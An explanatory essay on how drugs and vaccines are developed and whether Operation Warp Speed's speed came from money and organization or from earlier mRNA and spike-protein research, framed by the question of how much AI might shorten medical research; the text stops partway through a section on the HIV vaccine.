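# Crash programs such as Operation Warp Speed as precedents for compressing scientific timelines

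## The steps from discovery to medicine, and where the time goes

A crash program is an urgent, centrally backed effort that spends heavily to finish research or engineering much sooner than normal. The United States ran many at once during the Second World War through a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which identified the military's pressing technical problems and hired universities and companies to work on them. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, count radar, atomic fission and mass-produced penicillin among the results. They add that Operation Warp Speed, the US government's 2020 Covid-19 vaccine effort, was explicitly modeled on the Manhattan Project.

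People cite penicillin and the Covid-19 vaccines as medical precedents when they ask how fast advanced AI could improve medicine. A new vaccine usually takes about ten years, but in 2020 two Covid-19 vaccines went from the virus's genetic sequence to public use in under a year. If urgency and money made that possible, a very large supply of machine intelligence might do the same for other diseases. But the speed may have depended on conditions that nobody can create in an emergency. Judging which is more likely requires knowing what normally takes up the ten years.

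### From a target to a patient

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed Operation Warp Speed while it was under way, and its reviews also describe the ordinary development process. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes a first, exploratory phase in which researchers look for a target and a candidate. A target is a part of a virus or of the body that a medicine could act on. A candidate is a drug or vaccine that might act on the target but that nobody has yet shown to work. For Covid-19, the target was the spike protein, which the virus uses to get into human cells.

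Researchers next test the candidate in cells and animals to see whether it is toxic and whether it has any useful effect. For a vaccine, they may run a challenge study, in which they vaccinate animals, expose them to the virus and see whether the animals stay well. Animals are an imperfect guide to people, but the results help the developer decide whether to continue. Before the first human trial in the United States, the developer must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object.

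Trials in people come in three phases. Phase 1 usually enrolls fewer than 100 healthy volunteers to look for side effects and how they change as the dose rises. Phase 2 enrolls from a few dozen to several hundred people to look for signs that the product works; vaccine developers also use it to settle the dose and schedule. Phase 3 enrolls from several hundred to many thousands of people and, for a vaccine, tests whether vaccinated people get the disease less often or less severely. Phases can overlap, and GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) notes that a product for a life-threatening condition sometimes goes to the FDA after only one or two of them.

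The FDA then reviews the evidence and decides whether the product is safe and effective for its intended use. For a vaccine, it also reviews the manufacturing process, so a company has to do some manufacturing before approval even on an ordinary schedule. Large-scale production is a separate step, in which makers produce the vaccine in bulk and then seal it into sterile vials or syringes. The sealing stage, known as fill-finish, needs its own plants. Distribution can also be difficult. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine needed freezers at −60°C or colder for long-term storage. After approval, the FDA may require further trials, known as phase 4, to learn more about the product's risks and best use.

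In *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (2013), Pronker, Weenen and colleagues calculated an average development time of 10.71 years for vaccine projects in development between 1998 and 2009, counting from the preclinical phase of cell and animal work. Some vaccines have taken much longer. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* (August 2020) gives 15 years each for the human papillomavirus and rotavirus vaccines, and 28 for influenza.

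Drugs are no quicker. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, give 8 to 10 years from the first human study to approval, and an average of 14 from the initial idea to launch, which leaves something like four to six years before anyone takes the drug. The latest figure for the human part is at the top of that range: a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). (IQVIA is a company that runs trials for drug makers.)

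Most drug candidates that enter clinical trials never become medicines. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, 47% of candidates got through phase 1, 28% of those got through phase 2, and 55% of those got through phase 3. Regulators eventually approved 92% of the candidates that companies submitted. At these rates, about 13 of every 100 candidates entering trials reach phase 3, and 6 or 7 are approved.

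Other ways of counting give higher success rates. Schuhmacher and colleagues found an average of 14.3% across 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, with a range of 8% to 23% between companies. They compared the number of active ingredients entering trials with the number of first approvals, partly because stage-by-stage rates don't properly account for trials that merge or skip phases. Their companies are also experienced and rich, so the figure may overstate the success rate of the industry as a whole. A fair summary is that between one in fifteen and one in seven drugs that enter trials are approved.

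That rate is no better than it was two generations ago. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) pooled published counts and found that about 90% of candidates failed in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. They attribute about 77% of failures to biology, mostly to drugs that did not work or were not safe. Several of these researchers belong to organizations that promote alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in showing that animal studies predict badly, but the failure rates come from other people's counts.

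### Four reasons a step takes time

The years add up from quite different kinds of delay, and it is worth keeping four of them apart.

First, someone must work out, for example, which protein to target or what shape of molecule will bind to it. So far, this is the part of the process where developers have used AI. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a small set of AI-enabled programs at young drug companies, most of which used AI to design a molecule against an already known target. Their phase 1 success rate was 75%, well above that of comparable programs without AI. In phase 2 they did about as well as the others. Meanwhile, the industry's development times got longer.

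Time also passes between trials, while a company's managers review the results of one before committing to the next and somebody finds the money. Officials at one vaccine company told GAO that they might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but that they took three weeks for Covid-19. An IQVIA Institute release of April 2025 put the gaps between trials at 17 months of a typical program, down from a peak of 32 months in 2022, and the institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps grew by three months in 2025. If the two figures measure the same thing, the gaps total about 20 months, or a sixth of the ten-year median. Some of that time surely goes to analysis and to preparing the next trial, so indecision alone accounts for less than the full 20 months.

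Some steps are delayed because something must be built first. Before the pandemic, other products already used most of the world's vaccine-making capacity, so making a new vaccine required building a plant or displacing another product. Slow deliveries of supplies can also delay production at a finished plant. Staff at one site making Covid-19 vaccines told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within one week.

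Researchers must also wait to see how a treatment affects people. If a vaccine needs two doses four weeks apart, nobody can learn what the full course does in less than four weeks, however many people work on the problem. Side effects take time to appear, and so do the infections that a vaccine is supposed to prevent. The length of the wait depends on the disease and on the endpoint, which is the outcome that a trial measures.

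Sorting the ordinary steps by these reasons takes some judgment, since nearly every step contains a little of each. A rough assignment looks like this:

| Step | What mostly takes the time |
|---|---|
| Finding a target and a candidate | Working things out |
| Animal studies | Observing bodies (the animals') |
| Gaps between trials | Deciding and paying |
| Enrolling volunteers | Paying for clinics and staff; waiting for suitable patients |
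| Running a trial | Observing bodies |
| Regulatory review | Working things out and deciding |
| Factories and supplies | Building, once someone has paid |
| Distribution | Building and paying |

The median time to fill a trial rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported. More clinics would presumably shorten enrollment, but they cannot increase the number of patients with a rare cancer. Part of the recent rise reflects a change in what companies are testing. Cancer trials filled faster in 2025 than before, but they still took longer than other trials and made up a larger share of the total, which raised the overall median.

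Failure spans the categories in the table. When a drug fails in phase 3, the years were spent observing patients, but the underlying problem was that nobody had worked out the biology beforehand. Better prediction would spare companies many such trials and give patients more medicines for the same money. It would not by itself shorten the development of a drug that was going to succeed anyway. People discussing AI and medicine often confuse getting more medicines with getting each one sooner.

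### Which steps wait for money

Steps in the ordinary process mostly happen one after another, though the science often does not require it. Two vaccine companies told GAO that they work in sequence partly to limit financial risk, because each phase is expensive, especially the later ones, and gives a better idea of whether the next will succeed. At the success rates above, a company that planned phase 3 trials for all 100 of its candidates at the outset would pay for 87 large trials that the usual order lets it avoid.

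Companies also delay building factories because of the financial risk. No biological constraint prevents a company from building one during phase 3, but if a vaccine fares like the average drug, a candidate entering phase 3 has only about an even chance of reaching the market, and few firms will risk their own money on a factory at those odds. In 2020 the federal government took over much of this risk. The same risk explains at least part of the months a company spends reviewing one trial's results before committing to the next, since it is largely being careful with a large sum of money.

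Other waits are scientific. Researchers should test a vaccine on a few dozen people before giving it to 30,000, and all six companies in Operation Warp Speed first collected early data on safety and immune response from small groups. But every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before its phase 1 trial was complete. The companies needed phase 1's early results to begin phase 3, but they could collect the later results while phase 3 ran.

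Animal studies fall somewhere in between. At least half of the companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. Some ran the animal work at the same time, and others relied on data from earlier vaccines made on the same platform, a general method, such as mRNA, that developers can reuse for different targets. One company could cite more than ten earlier animal toxicology studies. A company with a wholly new method would have had none, so it would have had a scientific reason to wait. To save time, one developer also skipped the search for the lowest effective dose, accepting that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed.

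### Emergency use authorization

Regulatory review also has a faster version, the emergency use authorization, which lets the FDA temporarily allow a product it has not approved. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The FDA must then find, among other things, that the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, that it is reasonable to believe the product may be effective, that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and that no adequate, approved alternative is available.

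The "may be effective" standard for emergency use authorization demands less certainty than full approval. GAO notes that the FDA can authorize a product before its developer has finished all the studies needed for approval, and the FDA's general guidance sets no minimum number or type of studies. An authorization generally lasts only as long as the emergency declaration, and the FDA can revoke it sooner, for instance if new data show that the product is unsafe or does not work. GAO also found in 2020 that the FDA did not consistently publish its scientific reviews for these authorizations, although it does for new drug approvals.

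For the Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for far more than the statutory minimum. It wanted phase 3 results that showed safety and effectiveness in "a clear and compelling manner", and the first two vaccines had them, with efficacy of about 95%. An application for a full vaccine license typically includes at least six months of safety data after the last dose, whereas these authorizations rested on a median of about two months. The trials continued afterwards to collect the rest. Authorization therefore saved roughly four months, at a modest risk, given the FDA's observation that most adverse events appear within six weeks of vaccination. Those four months matter a great deal in a pandemic, but they account for very little of the difference between a ten-year vaccine timeline and a one-year one.

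### Three explanations of the speed

Something else must account for most of the speed, and there are three main explanations. One is that organization and money set the pace. Governments paid for many candidates and for factories before anyone knew what would work, which removed the delays that come from financial caution. Another is that earlier discoveries made the speed possible, since a crisis effort has to draw on "the basic knowledge at hand", a phrase Gross and Sampat quote from the wartime science administrator James Conant. The third is that progress is limited by a shortage of intelligence, and that machines supplying it in abundance could shorten medical research well beyond anything the crash programs managed. These views differ on whether money can bring the same speed for a disease whose biology nobody yet understands, whether intelligence is the main limit on most projects,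 and how much of the time spent observing patients could be saved by better thinking.

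## The view that organization, money and accepted risk set the pace

People who credit organization and money think that most of an ordinary vaccine timeline consists of waits that a government can pay to remove. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, was the scientific head of Operation Warp Speed. Matthew Hepburn, a doctor and retired army colonel, led its vaccine development work for the Defense Department. In *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020), published while the trials were still running, they wrote that the government would use its full capacity so that "no technical, logistic, or financial hurdles hinder vaccine development or deployment". They would choose among vaccines that companies were already developing, rather than look for new ones, and then run testing and production at the same time at public expense.

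Others have since drawn general lessons from the plan. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues (2024), in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, call the program's very large budget "perhaps the single key feature", since most of its other features would not have worked without it. Two of them work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that studies how governments can speed up innovation. The institute's *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) lists four features worth copying: a clear commercial goal, a government willing to carry investment risk, a single strategy across agencies, and simpler regulation. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, find some of the same practices in the wartime research effort, including parallel funding and manufacturing at risk, which means making a product before anyone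 knows whether it works.

One successful forecast supports this view. When President Trump announced the program on May 15, 2020, and promised a vaccine by the end of the year, Slaoui called the promise "very credible". Skeptics answered that nobody had taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four years, according to BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021). Slaoui's forecast proved correct. One correct forecast doesn't prove the view, but it is some evidence for it, because Slaoui made the forecast publicly and early enough that it could have proved wrong.

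### Eleven months, by date

Chinese scientists made the virus's genetic sequence public on January 10, 2020. By January 13, scientists at the biotechnology company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled the design of their vaccine, and the first volunteer received it 63 days later, on March 16, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

The government was slower to organize. Peter Navarro, a White House economic adviser, called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines in a February 9 memo. In April, Robert Kadlec, the health department's head of preparedness, and Peter Marks, the FDA official in charge of vaccines, wrote the proposal that became Operation Warp Speed, according to *Inside Operation Warp Speed* in American Affairs. The program launched in May. The FDA published guidance for Covid-19 vaccine developers in June, and the first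 phase 3 trials began in July. In early November, Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced that their vaccine appeared to be more than 90% effective. The FDA authorized it on December 11 and Moderna's a week later. Americans outside the trials began getting injections on December 14.

The first American authorization came 336 days after the sequence. *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?* (Joi, 2022) gives 326 days to the first emergency authorization, which fits Britain's authorization of the Pfizer vaccine on December 2.

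Operation Warp Speed did not exist for the first 126 of the 336 days, and Moderna's vaccine had already been in human trials for two months when the program began. The program therefore can't explain the fast start, though the NIH contributed public money and scientists to it. Warp Speed's contribution must have come between May and December, and in manufacturing.

General Gustave Perna, the program's chief operating officer, testified to a Senate committee that vaccine developers in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 already had animal data when the outbreak began, but still took 12 months to get from the first human trial to phase 3 (Perna, 2021, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*). Covid-19 vaccine developers took about four months, from March to July. The Ebola teams had to work in some of the poorest countries in the world, so better organization doesn't explain all of this large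 difference.

### Which steps changed

In an interview for Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Slaoui said the program's staff had worked out "the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't". The GAO audit introduced earlier is the most careful outside check on what the companies then did.

GAO began with a scale of nine technology readiness levels, which the health department uses to judge how mature a medical product is. Level 1 is a review of existing knowledge, level 6 includes the first human trial, and level 9 covers work after approval. The auditors turned the scale's criteria into a questionnaire and sent it to all six companies. They also interviewed each company, collected documents and, where they could, checked the answers against published studies. They concluded that vaccine development "generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations". Every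 company said the main difference from normal times was the compressed timeline.

| Treatment | Step | In 2020 | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapped | Animal studies and phase 1 | Ran together at some companies | GAO |
| Overlapped | Phase 1 and phase 3 | Phase 3 began while phase 1 continued | GAO |
| Overlapped | Preparing clinics for phase 3 | Began as companies applied to start phase 1 | Perna |
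| Overlapped | Large-scale manufacturing | Began during the trials | GAO |
| Shortened | Reviewing phase 2 results | Three weeks, not six months, at one company | GAO |
| Shortened | Signing a federal contract | Three weeks, not six months | American Affairs |
| Shortened | Issuing FDA guidance | Two weeks, not a year, in one instance | D’Souza and colleagues |
| Shortened | Safety follow-up before release | A median of two months, not at least six | GAO |
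| Kept whole | Animal tests of protection | All six companies did them | GAO |
| Kept whole | A small trial before a large one | All six companies did one | GAO |
| Kept whole | Large phase 3 trials | 30,000 to 50,000 people each | Perna |

This is good evidence for the view because it shows that the companies gained speed mostly by doing the usual steps closer together, not by skipping the main tests. But for four of the six companies, GAO had to rely at least partly on what company staff told it, without documents to confirm every point. All six also said that earlier work on their platforms had helped, and funding in 2020 could not have produced that work.

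Some of the time savings credited to the government may have come from a company. The Institute for Progress describes the drop from six months to three weeks as a faster FDA review between phase 2 and phase 3, but the figures match those already quoted from a company's account of its own data review. If these are the same six months, the saving came mainly from the company's decision to hurry. The program may have encouraged that decision by taking over the financial risk, which is different from speeding up the FDA's review.

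### Command, contracts and factories

Slaoui and Perna ran the program together and reported to a board that included the secretaries of health and defense and White House officials. The board could make decisions without further White House clearance. Amanda Arnold interviewed people involved in the program for *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A senior defense official told her that pairing a drug company executive with a logistics expert was "the magic combination". The official said earlier responses had worked by consensus among government health experts, which took time to reach.

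Each vaccine had its own coordination team, with specialists from industry and government. Any agency other than the FDA had to inform the team's leader before contacting the manufacturer. A company could therefore take a problem to one team, which would deal with the different departments.

The program did much of its contracting through "other transaction agreements", a type of federal contract exempt from many procurement rules. Arnold notes that the guidebook for these agreements is 53 pages long, while the main federal procurement regulations fill 1,988. The agreements accounted for about $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion. The exemption also reduced accountability, since the agreements left less of a public record of how officials spent the money.

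Some of the most practical help was with supplies. The Defense Production Act lets federal agencies put a priority rating on a contract, which obliges the supplier to fill that order before unrated ones. By December 2020, officials had placed ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. A rating gives one buyer priority but doesn't increase the total supply, so Hepburn's group also spent the summer mapping the whole supply chain and paying to fill gaps. One company received $143 million to make a new kind of vial for very cold storage.

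The program also gave manufacturers staff and routine practical help, which probably saved weeks. It put government staff into vaccine plants to report problems as they arose. The Defense Department lent 16 people to do quality control at two sites until the manufacturers could hire their own. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction, including two new production suites at one plant, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians needed to install and certify equipment.

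The evidence supports only "probably," because most of what outsiders know about the program's inner workings comes from the people who ran it. The Institute for Progress relied on a book by Paul Mango, a leader of the program, and on interviews with its staff. D'Souza and colleagues combined press accounts with an interview with Kadlec, and American Affairs relied heavily on Hepburn. Gross and Sampat, who have studied the wartime records closely, call Warp Speed "notoriously opaque" and expect a fuller assessment only when historians can read its files.

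### What it cost

Published totals for Operation Warp Speed run from $13 billion to more than $30 billion. GAO reported about $13 billion by the end of 2020 for developing, making and distributing vaccines. D’Souza and colleagues give $18 billion as the usual official number, but add that Kadlec and Mango put it at $26 to $30 billion. Perna told the Senate that contracts totaled more than $31 billion.

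Much of the disagreement seems to come from the date of the count and whether it includes drugs as well as vaccines. Gross and Sampat found that the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department office that handled most of the program's funding, had $26.5 billion in Covid-19 contracts by April 2021. About three quarters of that, roughly $20 billion, was for vaccines, which is close to the usual official number. BARDA had authority to spend less than $3 billion in total from 2014 to 2018, so the increase was enormous on any count.

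### The six candidates

Officials started with more than a hundred possible vaccines. To qualify, a candidate needed good animal or early human data, a realistic chance of entering phase 3 between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Slaoui and Hepburn planned to back eight vaccines, two on each of four platforms, so that a flaw in one platform would not cause the whole effort to fail. The program publicly announced six vaccines on three platforms.

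An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the virus's spike protein. A viral vector vaccine uses a different virus, altered so that it can't reproduce, to deliver the gene for that protein. A protein vaccine, the most established of the three types, contains the purified spike protein, usually with an ingredient to strengthen the immune response.

| Company | Platform | GAO's readiness level, January 2021 | Outcome in the United States |
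|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 8 | Authorized December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 8 | Authorized December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | 7 | Authorized February 2021; use later restricted because of rare side effects |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 7 | Never authorized, though widely used abroad |
| Novavax | Protein | 6 | Authorized July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | 6 | Never authorized |

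Four out of six is a very good result by the standards of vaccine development, but not all six moved fast. Sanofi and GSK, two of the most experienced vaccine makers in the world, were using a proven platform. In December 2020 they announced a long delay to improve their formula, because the vaccine had produced too weak an immune response in older adults. In January 2021 theirs was the only one of the six not yet in phase 3. Novavax had reached phase 3 but had not finished validating its manufacturing process at full scale, so GAO rated it no higher than Sanofi and GSK. Novavax's authorization came 19 months after Pfizer's.

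Merck, another leading vaccine maker, dropped out in January 2021. It had been developing a vaccine on the fourth platform on the program's list, a weakened live virus that can still multiply in the body. *Targeting COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy in Minority Populations in the US* lists Merck and its nonprofit partner, IAVI, among the recipients of direct government funding, although the program never invested heavily in that platform.

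These companies worked in the same emergency under the same regulator, and all six had the program's support. Moderna differed from Sanofi and GSK mostly in the vaccine itself and how readily each company could make it. Organization and money gave all six candidates a chance to be fast but could not make a weak formula work on schedule.

The selection rules also make the program's effect look larger than it was. Officials chose candidates partly because they seemed able to reach phase 3 within months, so some would have been developed unusually quickly under any management. A program that chose at random from the original hundred vaccines would have had a worse record.

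### Pfizer's separate path

Pfizer's case comes closest to testing whether the government's money set the pace. The company turned down the program's development funding and still finished first. The government instead placed an order of roughly $2 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if the FDA authorized or approved the vaccine. Pfizer's chief executive said the arrangement would "liberate" the company from government bureaucracy. American Affairs suggests that Pfizer also wanted to protect its patents from the public claims that can come with federal research money.

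Moderna, by contrast, received $2.48 billion from Operation Warp Speed to develop its vaccine and produce 100 million doses, while Pfizer invested $2 billion of its own money, according to Quillette's *The End of Pestilence* (2021). Economists call payment toward the cost of trying push funding and payment only for success pull funding. Moderna had both. The United States gave Pfizer only pull funding, although BioNTech received $445 million from the German government for development and manufacturing.

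Pfizer finished a week ahead of Moderna without federal development money. If that money had set the pace, Pfizer should have finished well behind. A company with Pfizer's cash and experience evidently did not need it to move quickly.

That result shows that the money did not have to come from Washington, but money and accepted risk may well have been necessary. Like the companies Warp Speed was paying, Pfizer ran large trials and prepared factories before it knew whether its vaccine worked. It covered more of the financial risk itself.

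It is harder to judge how much the advance order contributed. Pfizer and BioNTech began human trials in the spring and the order came in July, so it cannot explain the early work. It may have made Pfizer more willing to spend on factories, but any company with an effective vaccine in 2020 could count on selling it, so Pfizer might have spent as much without the order. I have no evidence of what its board would have done.

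Pfizer also depended on parts of the effort unrelated to development money. It worked from the same FDA guidance as everyone else. In December 2020 its chief executive complained of "critical supply limitations" and suggested that the government use the Defense Production Act to put Pfizer's orders first. Hepburn answered that helping one large company this way could crowd out smaller ones, and that it was better to create enough capacity for all of them.

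Moderna probably did need the money. It was a small company with little experience of large trials, and the NIH had to help it recruit enough minority volunteers. D'Souza and colleagues doubt that such a company could have raised enough private capital in time for a trial of that size and the factories to follow. Without federal support, the United States might well have ended 2020 with one authorized vaccine instead of two, and far fewer doses on the way.

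### Fewer doses than promised

The program's stated goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By January 31, companies had released 63.7 million doses, 21% of the goal and about 32% of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to supply by the end of March.

How far the program fell short depends on which promise it is judged by. The health department gave a date for the first doses but not for the last. Perna described the aim as tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and enough for 300 million Americans by mid-2021. By that measure, the program narrowly kept to its schedule in December, with just over 20 million doses delivered. At the launch, however, Slaoui had predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury points out was about ten times too high.

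Production fell short because of the shortages of plants and materials described earlier, and because manufacturers had trouble finding trained staff. One company representative also told GAO that vaccine production generally has to build up gradually. Manufacturing fell furthest short of the forecast, which is a little awkward for this view because money and logistics ought to help most there. Even so, if the companies had waited for approval before scaling up, as is usual, they would have had almost nothing to ship in December. Because they started early, deliveries of both vaccines began within 24 hours of authorization.

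Europe is a rough comparison. The European Commission spent months negotiating with the same companies and, according to an American Affairs article arguing for industrial policy, got slightly lower prices but "almost no supply". That is surely an exaggeration, but Europe did start slowly even though the vaccines already existed. This suggests that contracts and early orders affected how many doses a government got more than how soon scientists had a vaccine.

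States were responsible for administering the doses the program delivered. By January 15, 2021, the program had distributed 31.2 million doses, of which states had administered 12.3 million.

### Lives saved

For the United States, D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospital admissions in their first ten months. The Institute for Progress puts the number of lives saved by May 2021 at 140,000. The two figures are compatible because the smaller one covers about half as much time.

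Worldwide estimates differ much more. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year based on officially reported Covid-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) estimated about 2.5 million over almost four years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million.

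The gap comes mainly from differences in method. Watson and colleagues simulated how the epidemic would have spread without vaccines, so their total includes people who escaped infection because others had been vaccinated. Ioannidis and colleagues combined estimates of the death rate from infection at each age with estimates of how well vaccination prevented death, and they assumed lower death rates. Because these rates are multiplied by billions of people, small changes in them greatly change the total.

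Both worldwide estimates compare the vaccines with having none at all, and they include vaccines that owed nothing to Operation Warp Speed. The value of the speed is the number of additional people who would have died if the same vaccines had come later. The American figure is closer to that, because a one-year delay would have left the country without vaccines for the ten months the figure covers, and most of the 235,000 people saved would have died. Only some of those lives can be credited to the program, since Pfizer's vaccine would probably have arrived at about the same time without the program's development money.

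## The view that earlier discoveries made the speed possible

All six companies in Operation Warp Speed told GAO that earlier work on their platforms had helped, and many scientists think this work is the main reason the vaccines came so quickly. On this view, a crash program uses knowledge that researchers built up slowly beforehand, mostly for other purposes, and the eleven-month figure covers only the final stage of the work. If that is right, the same money and urgency would achieve much less against a disease that scientists understand poorly.

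In *The mRNA vaccine revolution is the dividend from decades of basic science* (2021), the microbiologist Casadevall traces the Covid-19 vaccines to work in molecular biology, lipid chemistry, microbiology and immunology. Thousands of papers contributed, and Casadevall thinks almost certainly nobody could have predicted that any one of them would help against a new virus. If so, a government facing an emergency can't simply order the discoveries it lacks.

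### What scientists knew before 2020

Since the 1980s, scientists have been able to make mRNA, the genetic instructions in Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, without growing cells. But the immune system treats mRNA from outside as a sign of infection. It responds with inflammation and can shut down the protein production these vaccines depend on.

Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania noticed that mRNA from mammalian cells did not provoke this reaction. They knew that many of the bases, or "letters", in natural RNA carry small chemical modifications that laboratory-made mRNA lacks. So they made mRNA with various modified bases and gave it to immune cells. In 2005 they reported that the modifications almost abolished the inflammatory response. Papers in 2008 and 2010 showed that modified mRNA also produced much more protein. The Nobel Assembly (2023) gave them the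 prize in medicine for this work, and the first two authorized Covid-19 vaccines both used modified mRNA.

Unprotected mRNA also breaks down quickly and has difficulty getting into cells, so researchers wrapped it in lipids, which are fatty molecules. In 1965 researchers showed that certain lipids assemble themselves into tiny hollow spheres, and in 1989 others used such spheres to carry mRNA into cultured cells, which then made the protein it encoded. Making the spheres suitable for patients took decades more. Pieter Cullis's laboratory at the University of British Columbia did much of that work. Moderna made further improvements after it turned to vaccines in 2013, as the Institute for Progress (IFP) recounts in a history of the technology. Trial results did not show until 2017 that an mRNA vaccine in lipid particles could produce a good immune response in people with tolerable side effects.

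Scientists also knew which part of the virus to aim at. In the 1980s, experiments on a coronavirus that infects birds showed that antibodies that attach to its spike protein could neutralize it. Outbreaks of two dangerous human coronaviruses, SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012, prompted much more research on the spike.

The last discovery concerned the spike's shape, which changes drastically as the virus fuses with a cell. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the shape the spike has before fusion. Researchers learned this from a different virus, RSV, which causes lung infections in infants. Following up the failure of an RSV vaccine in 1966, they identified the pre-fusion form of RSV's equivalent protein in 2013 and found that it made a better target. In 2016 they worked out the pre-fusion structure of a human coronavirus's spike. By 2017 they had found that replacing two amino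 acids with proline would hold the spikes of both SARS and MERS in their pre-fusion shape.

Some of these discoveries were more necessary than others. AstraZeneca's vaccine used a spike without the two prolines and still protected people. But no one could have made an effective mRNA vaccine without some way of getting mRNA into cells.

### The design work in January 2020

When Chinese scientists released the new virus's sequence, very little remained to design. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes what the NIH and Moderna did next. Within 24 hours, researchers had found the matching place in the new spike and substituted the two prolines on a computer, without running experiments to check the design. Within five days, they had started making vaccine of the quality required for human trials, before testing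 it in animals.

| Days after the sequence | Moderna's vaccine |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers add the two prolines to the new spike |
| 5 | Production for the human trial begins |
| 25 | Vaccine arrives for animal experiments |
| 40 | Tests confirm an immune response in mice |
| About 46 | Moderna ships vaccine for the human trial |
| 66 | First volunteer receives a dose |
| 140 | Phase 2 begins |
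| 343 | The FDA authorizes the vaccine |

The researchers could take that risk because they had spent years studying MERS. An mRNA vaccine encoding the stabilized MERS spike had protected mice from a lethal dose of that virus. This work qualifies Casadevall's point about unpredictability. Nobody planned the lipid chemistry of the 1960s with a pandemic in mind, but NIH scientists studied MERS to prepare for a related virus. Corbett and colleagues note that 24 other virus families infect humans, and they propose preparing for those in the same way.

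The mRNA platform also saved time. Corbett and colleagues estimated that producing cell lines and trial-quality protein for a conventional protein vaccine takes more than a year, while the mRNA equivalent takes weeks. That helps explain why the program's two protein vaccines fell behind.

Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. The two successful companies had researched the technology for years and had experience testing it against other diseases. Okuyama also credited government support, and with only three companies to compare, it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

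The Covid-19 vaccines were still developed quickly, even though the research behind them goes back to 2005, because the ten-year average for an ordinary vaccine also leaves out earlier basic research. Earlier science can therefore explain the difference between ten years and one only if it was unusually complete for Covid-19. It seems to have been, since in January 2020 researchers already had the target, a way to stabilize it, and a delivery method that they had tried in people.

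### What the earlier research cost

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) tried to add up what the American government had paid to develop the vaccines in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*. They used patents and published histories to identify 205 researchers connected with the key inventions, then traced those researchers' papers to 2,676 NIH grants. Two of the team independently judged how closely each grant related to the vaccines, and the team counted only the 34 with a direct connection. They then added spending by BARDA and the Defense Department.

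The total for 1985 to 2019 was $337 million. From January 2020 to March 2022 the government spent $31.6 billion, nearly a hundred times as much. Of the later money, $29.2 billion bought doses, and the cost of doses depends mainly on how many people need them, so the comparison does not show that a small investment in science made everything else possible. Pandemic spending on research and development was about $2.4 billion, or seven times the earlier total.

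Even that ratio is probably too high, because Lalani and colleagues think $337 million is a substantial underestimate. It excludes $5.9 billion in indirectly related grants and all spending by companies, foundations and other governments. But not all of the $337 million went to basic discoveries. The largest item was $148 million that BARDA awarded Moderna in 2016 to develop a Zika vaccine.

Pfizer turned down federal development money, but Lalani and colleagues point out that Pfizer and BioNTech relied on licensed technology from publicly funded research.

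### The HIV vaccine

HIV shows that money and determination are not enough to produce a vaccine. On April 23, 1984, Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, which she had already called the government's top health priority. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), an official briefing paper of the same date, predicted that a vaccine "should be ready for clinical testing" within two years, and Heckler gave reporters the same estimate. The forecast was only for the start of trials, but the science journalist Judith Randal doubted even that at the time, according to a later account in MIT Technology Review.

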